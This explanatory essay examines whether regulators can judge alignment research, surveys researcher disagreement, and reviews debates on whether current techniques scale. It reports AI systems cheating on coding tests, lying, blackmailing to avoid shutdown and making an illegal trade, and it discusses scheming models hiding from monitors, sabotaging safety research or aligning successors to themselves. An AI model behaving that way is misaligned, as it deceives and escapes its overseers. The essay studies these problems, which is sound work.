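# Disagreement among researchers over what counts as good alignment work, and whether regulators can review it

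## What would be reviewed, and the argument that it cannot be

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. The last condition makes the problem hard, because a system that behaves well only when checked would pass every check. Milder failures already occur. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites the developer Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that had no solution. Whoever sets such a task wants a working program, or at least an honest report that there isn't one.

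Some definitions are wider. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) asks that a system's objectives stay compatible with human values even under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, and places alignment within a larger field of AI safety that also includes company procedures and governance standards. Researchers can argue about technique without settling the separate question of whose values should count.

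They pursue that technique through research agendas, which are lines of work with a shared method or aim and a shared account of how the work would make AI safe. Lowering cholesterol to prevent heart attacks is similar, because it combines a daily task with an explanation of why that task should reduce heart attacks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out an influential early agenda. It named five problems, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025): harmful side effects, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task), oversight of systems whose work people struggle to check, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions change. This agenda led to work on constraining harmful behaviour and on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to explain or predict its behaviour.

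A camp is a looser group of researchers who share assumptions about how hard alignment is and what kind of work addresses it. Back specialists are similarly divided between those who expect exercise to relieve most pain and those who suspect a structural fault that needs surgery, and the two groups will read the same scan differently. In AI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable. A researcher who agrees with him has little reason to be impressed by a ten-point gain from a current method.

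A proxy is something measurable that stands in for alignment, such as a model's score on a test of honesty. An exam grade stands in for a pupil's understanding in the same way.

### Why somebody has to judge the effort

If a law only required AI developers to do alignment research, a developer could comply by rerunning last year's benchmark, or by paying for a careful study of a problem its models do not have. If the law is supposed to improve safety, someone has to judge whether the research is good.

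In fields from environmental law to health care, American law reduces or removes the liability of organisations that can show they have "effective" internal compliance structures. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec (2003) found little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they do not. She argued that much of what firms had built may be for show.

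Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, defend what they call management-based regulation, in which a firm writes its own plan for finding and reducing risks, carries it out, documents the changes and may have to open the plan to auditors. Regulators use this approach where the things they regulate vary too much for one fixed rule, as chemical works and food plants do, and where each firm knows its own operation better than any official could. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that link such rules in other industries to less toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses, though they add that good results are "never guaranteed". In those industries, officials can eventually find out whether the plans are working by counting illnesses and measuring emissions. A regulator reviewing alignment plans has no comparable count, so it would have to judge the plans themselves.

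### One submission, two kinds of review

Procedural review means checking that a developer took the required steps and produced the required documents. Substantive review means judging whether the safety work is good and supports the claims made for it.

In an invented case, a developer wants to release a model and claims that it will not deceive its users. The developer submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The evidence has three parts. On an honesty benchmark of 4,000 questions, the model answered honestly 98.5% of the time. An outside firm spent two weeks red-teaming the model (trying to provoke bad behaviour) and found nothing serious. The developer also built a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity. The probe caught 95% of the lies told by a model organism, which is a model the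 developer had deliberately trained to lie in order to study the flaw.

| Part of the submission | Procedural review | Substantive review |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty benchmark | Did the developer run the whole benchmark on the version it will release? | Do the questions resemble situations in which lying would pay? What happened in the 60 failures? |
| Red-teaming | Did the outside firm get the time and access that company policy promises? | Did the testers know how to look for deception? Could the model tell that it was under test? |
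| Probe | Does the report describe the probe and give its error rate? | Would a detector built on trained-in lies catch lies that arise some other way? |
| Overall claim | Did the responsible executive sign before the release date? | Do these results, taken together, support "will not deceive its users"? |

The submission could pass everything in the middle column and fail everything in the right-hand one. An accountant could handle much of the middle column. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction, between compliance and adequacy reviews. A compliance review assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework, which is its policy for handling catastrophic risks. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework, and the way the company implements it, are good enough for those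 risks. They propose using one of the Big Four accounting firms for the most basic compliance review, and add domain experts only for the fullest version.

Even detailed published assessments can be limited to procedure. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Laws in California and the EU now refer to such frameworks. The highest score was 34% and the median was 18%. The criteria test whether a framework describes a process, and the paper acknowledges that they do not test whether the process is well designed. A company could earn a good mark for defining the level of capability at which extra safeguards start, but set that level too high to catch a dangerous model in time. It could also promise outside audits but hire auditors who lack the expertise. Even scoring procedure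 required judgement, and Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable evaluators might score the same passage differently.

They write that they would have needed internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work in order to judge quality. A regulator with legal powers could get access to both.

### The argument against substantive review

Another objection would survive full access. It has four steps.

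1. Substantive review needs criteria of good alignment work.
2. Nobody can measure alignment directly, so the criteria must come from expert judgement.
3. Experts disagree about what good alignment work is.
4. So the criteria will be either empty or one camp's.

A criterion vague enough for every camp to accept, such as "Developers shall use appropriate methods", excludes nothing, and a reviewer who has only that to apply will end up counting documents. A more specific criterion, such as a requirement for interpretability evidence, will exclude some researchers' work, and they will object, with some justification, that the regulator has taken a side.

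Step 1 is hard to deny. If a panel passed or failed submissions by feel, a developer that failed would not know what to fix, and a court would have nothing to check the decision against.

Step 2 needs more support, and there is a good deal for its first half. Developers cannot put a very capable system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does any. So, as Bowkis and colleagues explain, researchers study proxies (honesty tests, model organisms, probes) and then judge how much they can infer about alignment from the results. This is easier in capabilities work, where a team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats, because the benchmark is usually close to what the team wants. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy when it lacks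 clear evaluation criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. Drawing a conclusion about alignment from proxy results is fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues think it is often worse than fuzzy, a "hard-to-supervise" task on which human judgement is systematically wrong rather than merely variable.

Navaie reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, while alignment research has to show that a system will not do something, across situations no test can list in full. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for most purposes, but a safety claim is about the other 0.1%. A model that hides bad behaviour during testing also passes just as cleanly as a model that has none to hide.

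*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) takes this argument furthest. It argues that benchmarking alignment is circular and that precise measurement is impossible. Developers train systems on proxies because they cannot write down the real objective. If they could reliably measure the gap between the proxy and the objective, they could build a better proxy, but they have no such measure. Following earlier work by Dotan and Milli, the paper adds that benchmarks also shape what a field regards as progress. If so, a regulator that adopted a benchmark would favour the research that scores well on it, which is a small-scale version of step 4.

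The circularity argument rules out an exact measure of alignment, but it leaves room for evidence. Observing misbehaviour, such as the 45% cheating rate, did not require a formal theory of human values. Bowkis and colleagues also limit their claim to sufficiently advanced systems, whose failures would be too dangerous to wait for. Step 2 is therefore strongest when a powerful model passes its tests and much weaker when a present-day model fails one.

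The second half of step 2 is easier to dispute. Even if nobody can measure alignment, some criteria may not depend on an expert's view of which alignment work is good. Navaie proposes criteria for the research record, such as whether outsiders can inspect and contest the evidence behind a claim, and he describes the goal as "auditability rather than certification". Researchers do not seem to meet such criteria yet. In his pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside red-team study of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is very small, and Navaie coded it alone. He calculates that the true share with independent verification could be as high as 27.8%. Even at that share, a regulator could not rely on the field's own checks.

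### Correct, important, and still true later

The word "disagree" in step 3 covers disputes of different kinds. Go back to the probe that caught 95% of the model organism's lies.

If someone doubts the number, the dispute is about correctness and is mostly crisp, because researchers can get the data, run the probe again and count. But somebody had to decide what counted as a lie and which situations to test, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that apparently crisp work is full of such choices. Still, two researchers from hostile camps could examine the same files and expect to agree on most of it.

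Someone else may accept the number but doubt that it matters. Interpretability researchers are now arguing over whether to measure progress by empirical results on tasks relevant to safety. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues against doing so because methods would then be kept for outscoring simpler techniques, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model. Supporters of the empirical measure would ask whether the probe detects lies better than a simpler method that reads only the model's answers, while critics who share the post's view would presumably ask whether anyone now knows how the model comes to lie. Rerunning the experiment will not settle the disagreement, because both sides already accept its result.

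A third researcher may accept the number and agree that detecting lies is the right aim, but expect the probe to stop working on a more capable model. A test on today's model cannot settle this dispute about scaling, because the question is how far results on today's model will hold for later ones.

The four-step argument depends on disputes about importance and scaling, since reviewers in every science already handle disputes about correctness by settling them or reporting them as open. Which disputes a reviewer has to consider depends partly on what the developer claims. If the developer claims only that the probe catches 95% of one model organism's lies, the reviewer only has to consider correctness. If it claims that the released model will not deceive its users, the reviewer also has to consider importance. If it plans to rely on the same probe for its next model, the reviewer has to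 consider scaling too.

### Whether alignment is "pre-paradigmatic"

Alignment researchers often explain their disagreements by calling the field pre-paradigmatic. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. A paradigm is a shared set of theories, methods and standards, including standards for what counts as a legitimate contribution. Before a field has one, its members agree on no theory or body of facts. Once it has one, they do "normal science", solving the puzzles the paradigm sets. A referee in a settled field can judge a stranger's paper because both of them learnt the same standards. If alignment has no paradigm, a regulator has no such standards to apply, and step 3 will stay true until the field acquires one.

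Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, disputes that label for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to work out the computations inside a neural network. Sharkey argues that it took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. In 1959 the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed what particular neurons do by finding the stimuli that excite them, and interpretability researchers now do much the same with artificial neurons. The "Donald Trump" neuron they reported in 2021 was a contribution for the same reason as the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron that neuroscientists reported in 2005. Sharkey grants that someone who sees the work as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic.

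His objection has some merit, but the inherited standards are standards for explaining networks. They help a reviewer decide whether a neuron really responds to Donald Trump, but are little help in deciding whether knowing this makes a model safer. An inherited paradigm also doesn't guarantee stable methods. Sharkey himself thinks the branch entered a crisis around 2025, centred on sparse dictionary learning, a technique that breaks a network's activity into components in the hope that each will stand for one concept. Its users still lack a satisfactory definition of the "features" they are looking for, and the technique has had mixed results on practical tasks. If a regulator had written it into a rule in 2024, a year later the regulator would have been enforcing a method whose assumptions researchers in the branch were openly questioning.

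## Which research agendas matter, according to maps and surveys

Step 3 of the argument, that experts disagree about what good alignment work is, needs evidence of how and how much they disagree. Some of this evidence comes from catalogues of what researchers are working on, and some from surveys of which work they think matters.

The consultancy Arb Research compiled the third edition of the annual Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, which covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts around 800 links into about 70 agendas. The review groups papers that share a method, an aim or, according to its *Methodology*, "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", so the entries are uneven. Anthropic's work on circuits, the groups of connected components that carry out a computation inside a model, is a coherent programme, while "iterative alignment" covers hundreds of company engineers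 who have no common leader and may not think of themselves as having an agenda.

The main division is between black-box work, which studies and adjusts a model's behaviour from outside, and white-box work (interpretability). Other sections cover designs meant to be safe by construction, the use of AI systems to align other AI systems, theory, groups of interacting AIs, and evaluation. A year earlier the main division was between "control" and "understanding", and the compilers expect to revise the scheme again.

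For most agendas, the compilers record how the work is supposed to make AI safe and a target case, which is how bad a situation the work has to cope with. Average-case work is for the models developers will probably get. Worst-case work should hold up even if a model is actively hostile, and pessimistic work lies in between. The compilers describe these labels as their best guess. They are not specialists in most of the agendas and spent about two hours on each, though they asked 50 researchers to check the parts those researchers knew. An agenda's own members might state its assumptions differently.

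### Two agendas side by side

| | Iterative alignment | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Daily work | Adjust a model's outputs until it behaves as intended | Design monitoring and restrictions that make a model usable even if it is working against its users |
| Assumption about the model | Training gives it no hidden objective of its own, and it will find deception hard without practice | It is misaligned and actively trying to subvert safety measures |
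| Target case | Average | Worst case |
| Who does it | Post-training teams at most AI companies, probably more than 500 people | Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic |

The two assumptions cannot both be true of the same model. If the model is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective), its good behaviour after iterative alignment may be part of the scheme. If it isn't, the control team has guarded against a nonexistent threat.

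But control researchers adopt their assumption for planning and don't have to believe it, just as people running a fire drill don't have to believe there is a fire. Companies that tune their models iteratively also fund control research, and nobody treats this as a contradiction.

Agent foundations is harder to reconcile with iterative alignment. Its researchers first want a mathematical account of agency and optimisation, to work out what any aligned system must be like and eventually design one that stays safe when it reflects on itself. Iterative alignment is based on the assumption that language models "don't seem very dangerous and might scale to AGI", with few surprises on the way. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.) Someone who accepts the agent foundations view has reason to doubt that tuning today's models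 will lead to useful progress.

Researchers with similar agendas also disagree. Researchers on "Guaranteed-Safe AI" want systems whose outputs provably meet a formal specification. Researchers on "asymptotic guarantees" suspect that formal verification may be too hard, and try to prove only that a safety process would work given enough data, training and network capacity.

The catalogue also reflects a particular view of which problems matter. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches agendas to 13 problems that the researcher David Dalrymple listed in 2023. An agenda can match several problems, and there are 128 matches in total. Three problems account for 79 of them: goals that generalise badly to new situations (29), superintelligent systems that fool human supervisors (26) and values that are hard to specify (24). No agenda addresses the worry that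 any plan good enough to prevent an AI catastrophe would be too complex for people to check.

That zero looks like a gap to anyone who accepts Dalrymple's list, but the compilers attribute the list to "one particular view of the field". According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Dalrymple has since cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

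### A survey that ranks the agendas

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which areas experts would fund. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. The survey listed 105 areas of AI reliability and security, a wider field than alignment, and asked respondents to rate only areas they knew.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each research area on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score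 out of 25. An area that averaged a neutral 3 on both statements would score 9.

Nine raters gave oversight and monitoring of LLM agents (tools that track what language models do when they carry out tasks on their own) an average of 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. Multiplied together, these give a score of about 19.7, which ranked fourth. Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow ranked first with 21.25, but only three people rated its importance, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had answered "neutral", it would have dropped to sixth.

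Six of the top ten areas concerned the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, while machine learning theory ranked lowest. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the tractability statement contributed to this. An agenda that needs twenty years will get a poor tractability score even from researchers who consider it important. Eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to extract information that a model has but does not output, averaged 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability, and ranked 39th.

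### What the averages hide

Suppose four experts rate two research agendas for importance. All four give agenda A a 3, while agenda B gets 1, 1, 5 and 5. Both agendas average 3, even though none of the experts gave B a 3. Two of them think B is vital and the other two think it is nearly worthless, whereas nobody has a strong view about A.

Variance, a standard measure of spread, is 0 for A and 5.33 for B. A ranking based on averages omits this difference. If both agendas also averaged 4 for tractability, for example, both would have a promise score of 12.

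O'Brien and colleagues reported variances, averaged across the two questions, for the areas with the most and least agreement. Building verifiable and robust AI architectures had the highest variance, at 2.80. Feature and circuit analysis, the part of interpretability that tries to identify a network's components and how they work together, was second at 2.56. Data centre security was third at 2.21, so wide disagreement is not limited to alignment. Raters picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would produce a variance of about 2.

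They did not publish individual ratings for these areas, but there were so few raters that readers can work out most of the ratings. Only one set of twelve whole-number ratings fits the tractability figures for verifiable architectures: five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s. None of the twelve raters was neutral on whether the area mattered. Eight or nine agreed that it did, and the rest disagreed.

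The seven raters of feature and circuit analysis were split on its importance, though their average of 3.43 could be read as mild interest. None of them chose 3, and their ratings were either 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 or 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. Both sets are close to the ratings for the invented agenda B.

The experts in this sample were divided over taking networks apart, but largely agreed that validating and applying interpretability methods is important. Of the eight who rated the importance of validating and applying these methods, seven agreed and one was neutral.

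Seven or twelve raters are too few to show how large the two sides are. If the seven were a random sample of experts on circuit analysis, the 95% confidence interval for the true average importance would run from about 1.8 to 5, which is most of the scale. The sample was also not random, since about nine in ten of the people invited did not respond. With 76 areas that have enough ratings to analyse, a few will look unusually divided or unusually united by chance. A small sample can still show that both opinions exist among people who consider themselves competent to judge the area, and Step 3 requires little more than this.

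O'Brien and colleagues found that the five areas with the least variance in ratings all concerned evaluation, monitoring or detection. This apparent consensus deserves more suspicion because respondents rated only the areas they knew, so the survey mostly misses disagreement between specialities. A theorist who thinks that monitoring agents is a distraction, for example, had no reason to select that category, and the nine people who rated it may share an enthusiasm that outsiders lack.

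O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy.

### Surveys that cross specialities

An older survey, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), did ask people about agendas other than their own. It collected answers from about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. Respondents generally did not believe that alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, less so about using AI to solve alignment, and least so about theory.

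They also predicted this ranking accurately when asked what other researchers thought. So theorists presumably knew that most of their colleagues would have chosen to work on something other than theory.

Berg and colleagues work at AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment and so has an interest in finding gaps in the field. The survey answers are also more than two years old. But O'Brien and colleagues found a similar preference for evaluation over theory in a sample recruited differently.

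Results also change when a survey defines experts more broadly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, about 10% of those emailed. Two-thirds were academics and only 9.3% worked on AI safety. Field asked about risk rather than particular agendas, but views on risk affect which agendas seem worth pursuing. On a five-point scale, agreement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated averaged 3.13, close to the midpoint. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Every average reported for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions.

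Field found two clusters of belief, one that AI is a controllable tool people can always switch off, and another that it is an agent that may develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. People in the tool cluster knew less of the safety literature, and Field suggests that their scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. His evidence for this is thin. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation) were more likely to reject the claim that risks are overstated, but the correlation was only 0.23, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to have read about it. Field also gave respondents a short text to read, usually a warning about advanced technology, and their views barely changed.

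Still, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many respondents evidently think that the risks are overstated but that researchers should attend to them anyway.

More recent polls come from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion to all sentient beings. For *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026), CaML polled a panel of 14, then opened the vote to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 July 2026. Among forum voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel was split on this claim, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 2.6.

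Neither group represents alignment researchers. CaML says its panel is probably more interested in animals and s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) than the field as a whole, and the voters all came from one forum. The panellists' comments are more useful than the percentages. One thought deceptive AIs would succeed in hiding only if developers trained them under strong pressure to hide or gave them a lot of influence over training. Another expected an arms race. They may have disagreed less about interpretability than about which circumstances the question referred to.

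### Conflict, or a sensible spread of bets

Researchers can choose different agendas without disagreeing about anything. Suppose two researchers think there is a 70% chance that future models will be honest enough for iterative alignment to suffice, and a 30% chance that the models will scheme, in which case only control will help. Suppose 500 people work on iterative alignment and 50 on control, and each doubling of either group brings the same benefit. The value of one more person is then proportional to the probability that the work is needed divided by the number of people already doing it, which is 0.7/500 = 0.0014 for iterative alignment and 0.3/50 = 0.006 for control.

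Both researchers should therefore join the control team, where each will add about four times as much, even though both think the world is more likely to need iterative alignment. If they were surveyed on where the next $10 million should go, they would look like members of the worst-case camp. Specialisation has a similar effect. A mathematician may work on agent foundations because their skills are useful there, and be glad that somebody else is testing models.

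Much of the variety in the Shallow Review could be of this kind. The 2024 survey is also consistent with this, because if researchers think the field is off track and its coverage is poor, it makes sense for some of them to try unpopular ideas.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that much of the disagreement arises because "alignment" covers several ideals, and work that advances one can set back another. It also argues that the disagreement is partly about facts. Its reasoning is that almost nobody wants AI to take over, so researchers who put some other ideal ahead of preventing a takeover must find a takeover implausible. But they might find a takeover quite likely and still work on something else, because they think others are better placed to prevent it or because they see no promising way to try.

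*Why They Disagree* (2025) better supports the claim that the disagreement is about facts. It analyses arguments about AI that prominent optimists and pessimists made on a popular podcast, and finds that they differ mainly in their forecasts and their accounts of cause and effect, and less in their moral views. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the arguments they make in public may not be the reasons they hold their views. But an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months reached the same conclusion. The experts' views converged little during that project, so disagreements about facts can be as hard to resolve as disagreements about values.

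The divided ratings of circuit analysis in O'Brien and colleagues' survey are the clearest sign of conflict. Some raters strongly agreed, and others strongly disagreed, that solving the area's core problems would prevent serious harm. A difference in speciality is unlikely to explain this, because all of them had chosen the category that includes circuit analysis as one they knew. Favouring different approaches under uncertainty could explain different answers about where to put an extra $10 million, but not this split. Either the raters understood "core problems" differently, or they hold opposite views about whether success would matter.

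It is still unknown how common such conflict is across the 70 agendas, because the surveys did not ask about it directly. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether an area was important, and Berg and colleagues asked whether a direction was promising. A low rating on either might mean that the respondent thought the work was useless, or only that others should do it. A better question would be whether a good result from another agenda would make the respondent more confident that a model was safe. Two researchers who favour different agendas could both say yes. A researcher who said no would object if a regulator accepted that result as evidence of safety, even if they were happy for the work to continue.

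## Whether current techniques will work on more capable systems

Researchers can agree that a technique works on today's models and still disagree about whether it will work on later ones. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be and marked it with other problems: the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P vs NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. At the steam-engine end, developers only have to notice faults and train them away. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) places alignment somewhere between the steam engine and Apollo, and guesses that researchers have done 10–20% of the work.

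### Three views of the next models

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, thinks that "the tools we have now will probably suffice". In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (Garriga-Alonso, 2025), he argues that models absorb a concept of good behaviour from human text in training, and that a little further training pushes them towards it. An older worry was that heavy reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results, would produce systems that pursue the reward ruthlessly. Developers have steadily increased its use, and in his view the models have mostly become better at doing what developers want.

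Garriga-Alonso also reinterprets a well-known experiment in which an AI trading agent, under pressure from its managers, made an illegal trade on inside information. He thinks the agent inferred that the managers wanted the trade and would rather not say so. The rate of such behaviour fell to nearly 0% when the experimenters strongly discouraged it in the agent's instructions, and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. Clearer instructions can fix the behaviour if ambiguous ones caused it.

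Jan Leike has seen similar evidence at Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Science team. Early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning cheated on coding tests, lied and, in test scenarios, blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he recalls writing a worried internal memo about this in 2025, which he says "didn't age well". His team added some training data aimed at blackmail-type behaviour, and its measured rate was essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. But he thinks researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models produce. Without that ability, he expects the work to feel like raising a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

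Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the same company, also considers current models well aligned and expects the problem to get much harder. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he revisits three risks he estimated in early 2024. At that time, he estimated a 5–10% chance that training on text alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model, and he has since lowered this to 1–5%. He also estimated a 10–15% chance that developers would accidentally reinforce a bad persona, one of the many characters a model can play.

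His largest figure, 20–25%, was for training on long-horizon tasks, such as running a business profitably for years. Acquiring resources and influence helps with such tasks, so the training rewards it. A model that develops long-term goals of its own also has a reason to behave well until training ends, because its developers would otherwise change those goals. Developers had done little training of this kind when Hubinger wrote, so the good behaviour of current models is only weak evidence against his main worry.

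Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. He also said that basic methods for using AI to help supervise AI had worked better than he expected.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think most of this work is aimed at the wrong problem. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when a system becomes generally capable and its abilities carry over to new domains but its alignment doesn't. The properties developers had trained into it then break. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he says that working out how to aim such a system at anything is harder than choosing the target. He says he doesn't think the problem is extraordinarily difficult technically. A big reason for his pessimism is that almost nobody works on the part he considers central.

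Yudkowsky made the point more sharply in the comments on Hubinger's post. Hubinger had compared the values Claude 3 Opus would arrive at, if someone could extend and refine them, with those an average person would arrive at, and called the comparison close. Yudkowsky replied that the model had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance. He expects that if a model had vastly more options, none of the preferences underneath the character it plays would lead to humane outcomes. He added that nobody could verify a clever solution by testing it on systems too weak to kill everyone if it failed.

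### Do failures show before they are catastrophic?

Garriga-Alonso argues for iteration because developers can fail at alignment many times and learn each time, as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. This works only if failures show up early, fixes carry over to the next model, and developers have time between models to learn.

In the discussion under *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, he argues that there will be early warning because new models are expensive, they improve slowly during training, and progress has been smooth. He concludes that no single model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone, so a misaligned model should embarrass its developer long before it can do anything worse. His example is xAI's Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025.

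Hubinger agrees that a sudden takeover is unlikely, but thinks a failure could be silent. Developers will probably use a misaligned model to help design its successor. If the model can align the successor to itself, it can leave any takeover to a more capable system, and nothing has to go visibly wrong before then. He also points out that developers caught the failures so far because they were easy to catch. The models often stated their bad intentions in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

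Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the underlying difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". A model that behaves well when it has no real chance of going rogue must also behave well when it has one, and developers can't safely test whether it will. Similarly, if a new cashier doesn't take £20 left on the counter, that is only weak evidence that they wouldn't steal from an open vault. Carlsmith suggests that developers could get the model to follow instructions in the safe situations, make sure it isn't faking, and study how its behaviour generalises until they have good reason to trust it in the dangerous ones. He thinks each step needs significant scientific progress.

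Garriga-Alonso replied that a saboteur would leave traces in its chain of thought or set off a probe, and that developers would have plenty of time to examine it with the previous model's help. Another commenter added that a model can do much less damage if it has to keep all planning out of its written reasoning. Hubinger answered that spoiling safety research may take hardly any reasoning. Someone else replied that it would take more if developers cross-checked the research carefully. By this stage the argument depends on how good the checks are and whether models keep reasoning where people can read it, and no longer on how smoothly AI progresses.

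### Do fixes carry over to the next model?

Garriga-Alonso argues that an aligned model can help people align the next one, which will be only slightly more capable and, for most of its training, less capable than its predecessor. He compares this to mathematical induction, with Claude 3 Opus as the first case.

An inductive argument that alignment carries over from each model to the next needs every step to hold. If each new model has a 95% chance of inheriting its predecessor's alignment, the chance that ten in a row do so is about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. People could improve these odds by noticing and repeating failed steps, but the argument would then again depend on failures being visible.

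His main evidence is an experiment in "sandwiching", in which people who lacked the expertise for a task worked with an AI model that had some of it. Together they did better than either did alone. Commenters on Hubinger's post doubted this would last. One had helped replicate part of the experiment and thought it worked because people and models knew different things. Participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly, and some seemed to just accept its answer when unsure of their own.

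That strategy works if, say, a person and a model each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly but miss different ones. It adds nothing once the model knows everything the person knows. Garriga-Alonso grants that a proper test will probably have to wait until superhuman models exist, or use weaker models in place of the people.

He also cites work by Cundy and Gleave, who trained a model against a lie-detecting probe. The share of lies fell from 25% to 5%, and the probe kept working throughout, although they did nothing to stop the model from learning to fool it. This is encouraging because many researchers expected trouble here, but the result comes from one kind of scenario and a model much weaker than those the dispute is about.

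Hubinger objects that the gaps in capability between successive models are growing. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model completes 50% of the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. This length has been doubling at roughly regular intervals. If successive models can complete tasks of one, two, four and eight hours, the gaps between them are one, two and four hours, so each supervisor is further behind the model it supervises than the previous supervisor was.

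A commenter who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, replied that the same figures can be read as showing a constant gap between successive models. If a two-hour task is split into two one-hour halves, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing each half, and so a 25% chance of completing both. Its successor, with a two-hour horizon, has a 50% chance of completing the whole task. The same comparison holds at four hours, eight hours and every later doubling. The commenter added that the index had been rising in a straight line.

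Hubinger conceded that the measurement is tricky, but doubted that people can always split up the task of overseeing a system smarter than they are. Testing whether they can would be more informative than studying the shape of the curve. The gap in capability stays manageable if an overseer can check a large piece of work by checking its parts, but an overseer half as capable as the system may miss a fault in how the parts fit together every time.

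Leike proposes a way to avoid part of this problem. He argues that developers only need a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and whose work they can still read. If they can trust that model, it can do the rest of the work needed to align a superintelligence. One difficulty is that alignment research is a fuzzy task, and Leike's own team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite spending much of the year on them. He thinks researchers can work around this by making progress measurable or by having models replicate the most interesting findings.

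Soares objects that small steps give no warning of the step that fails. Garriga-Alonso answers that the theory behind this objection has already made bad predictions, since AI has not passed the range of human intelligence in minutes and today's models don't behave like ruthless optimisers. Those bad predictions are a fair reason to trust the theory less, but they don't refute the sharp left turn, which Soares places at a level of capability that models had not reached.

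### Is there time to learn between models?

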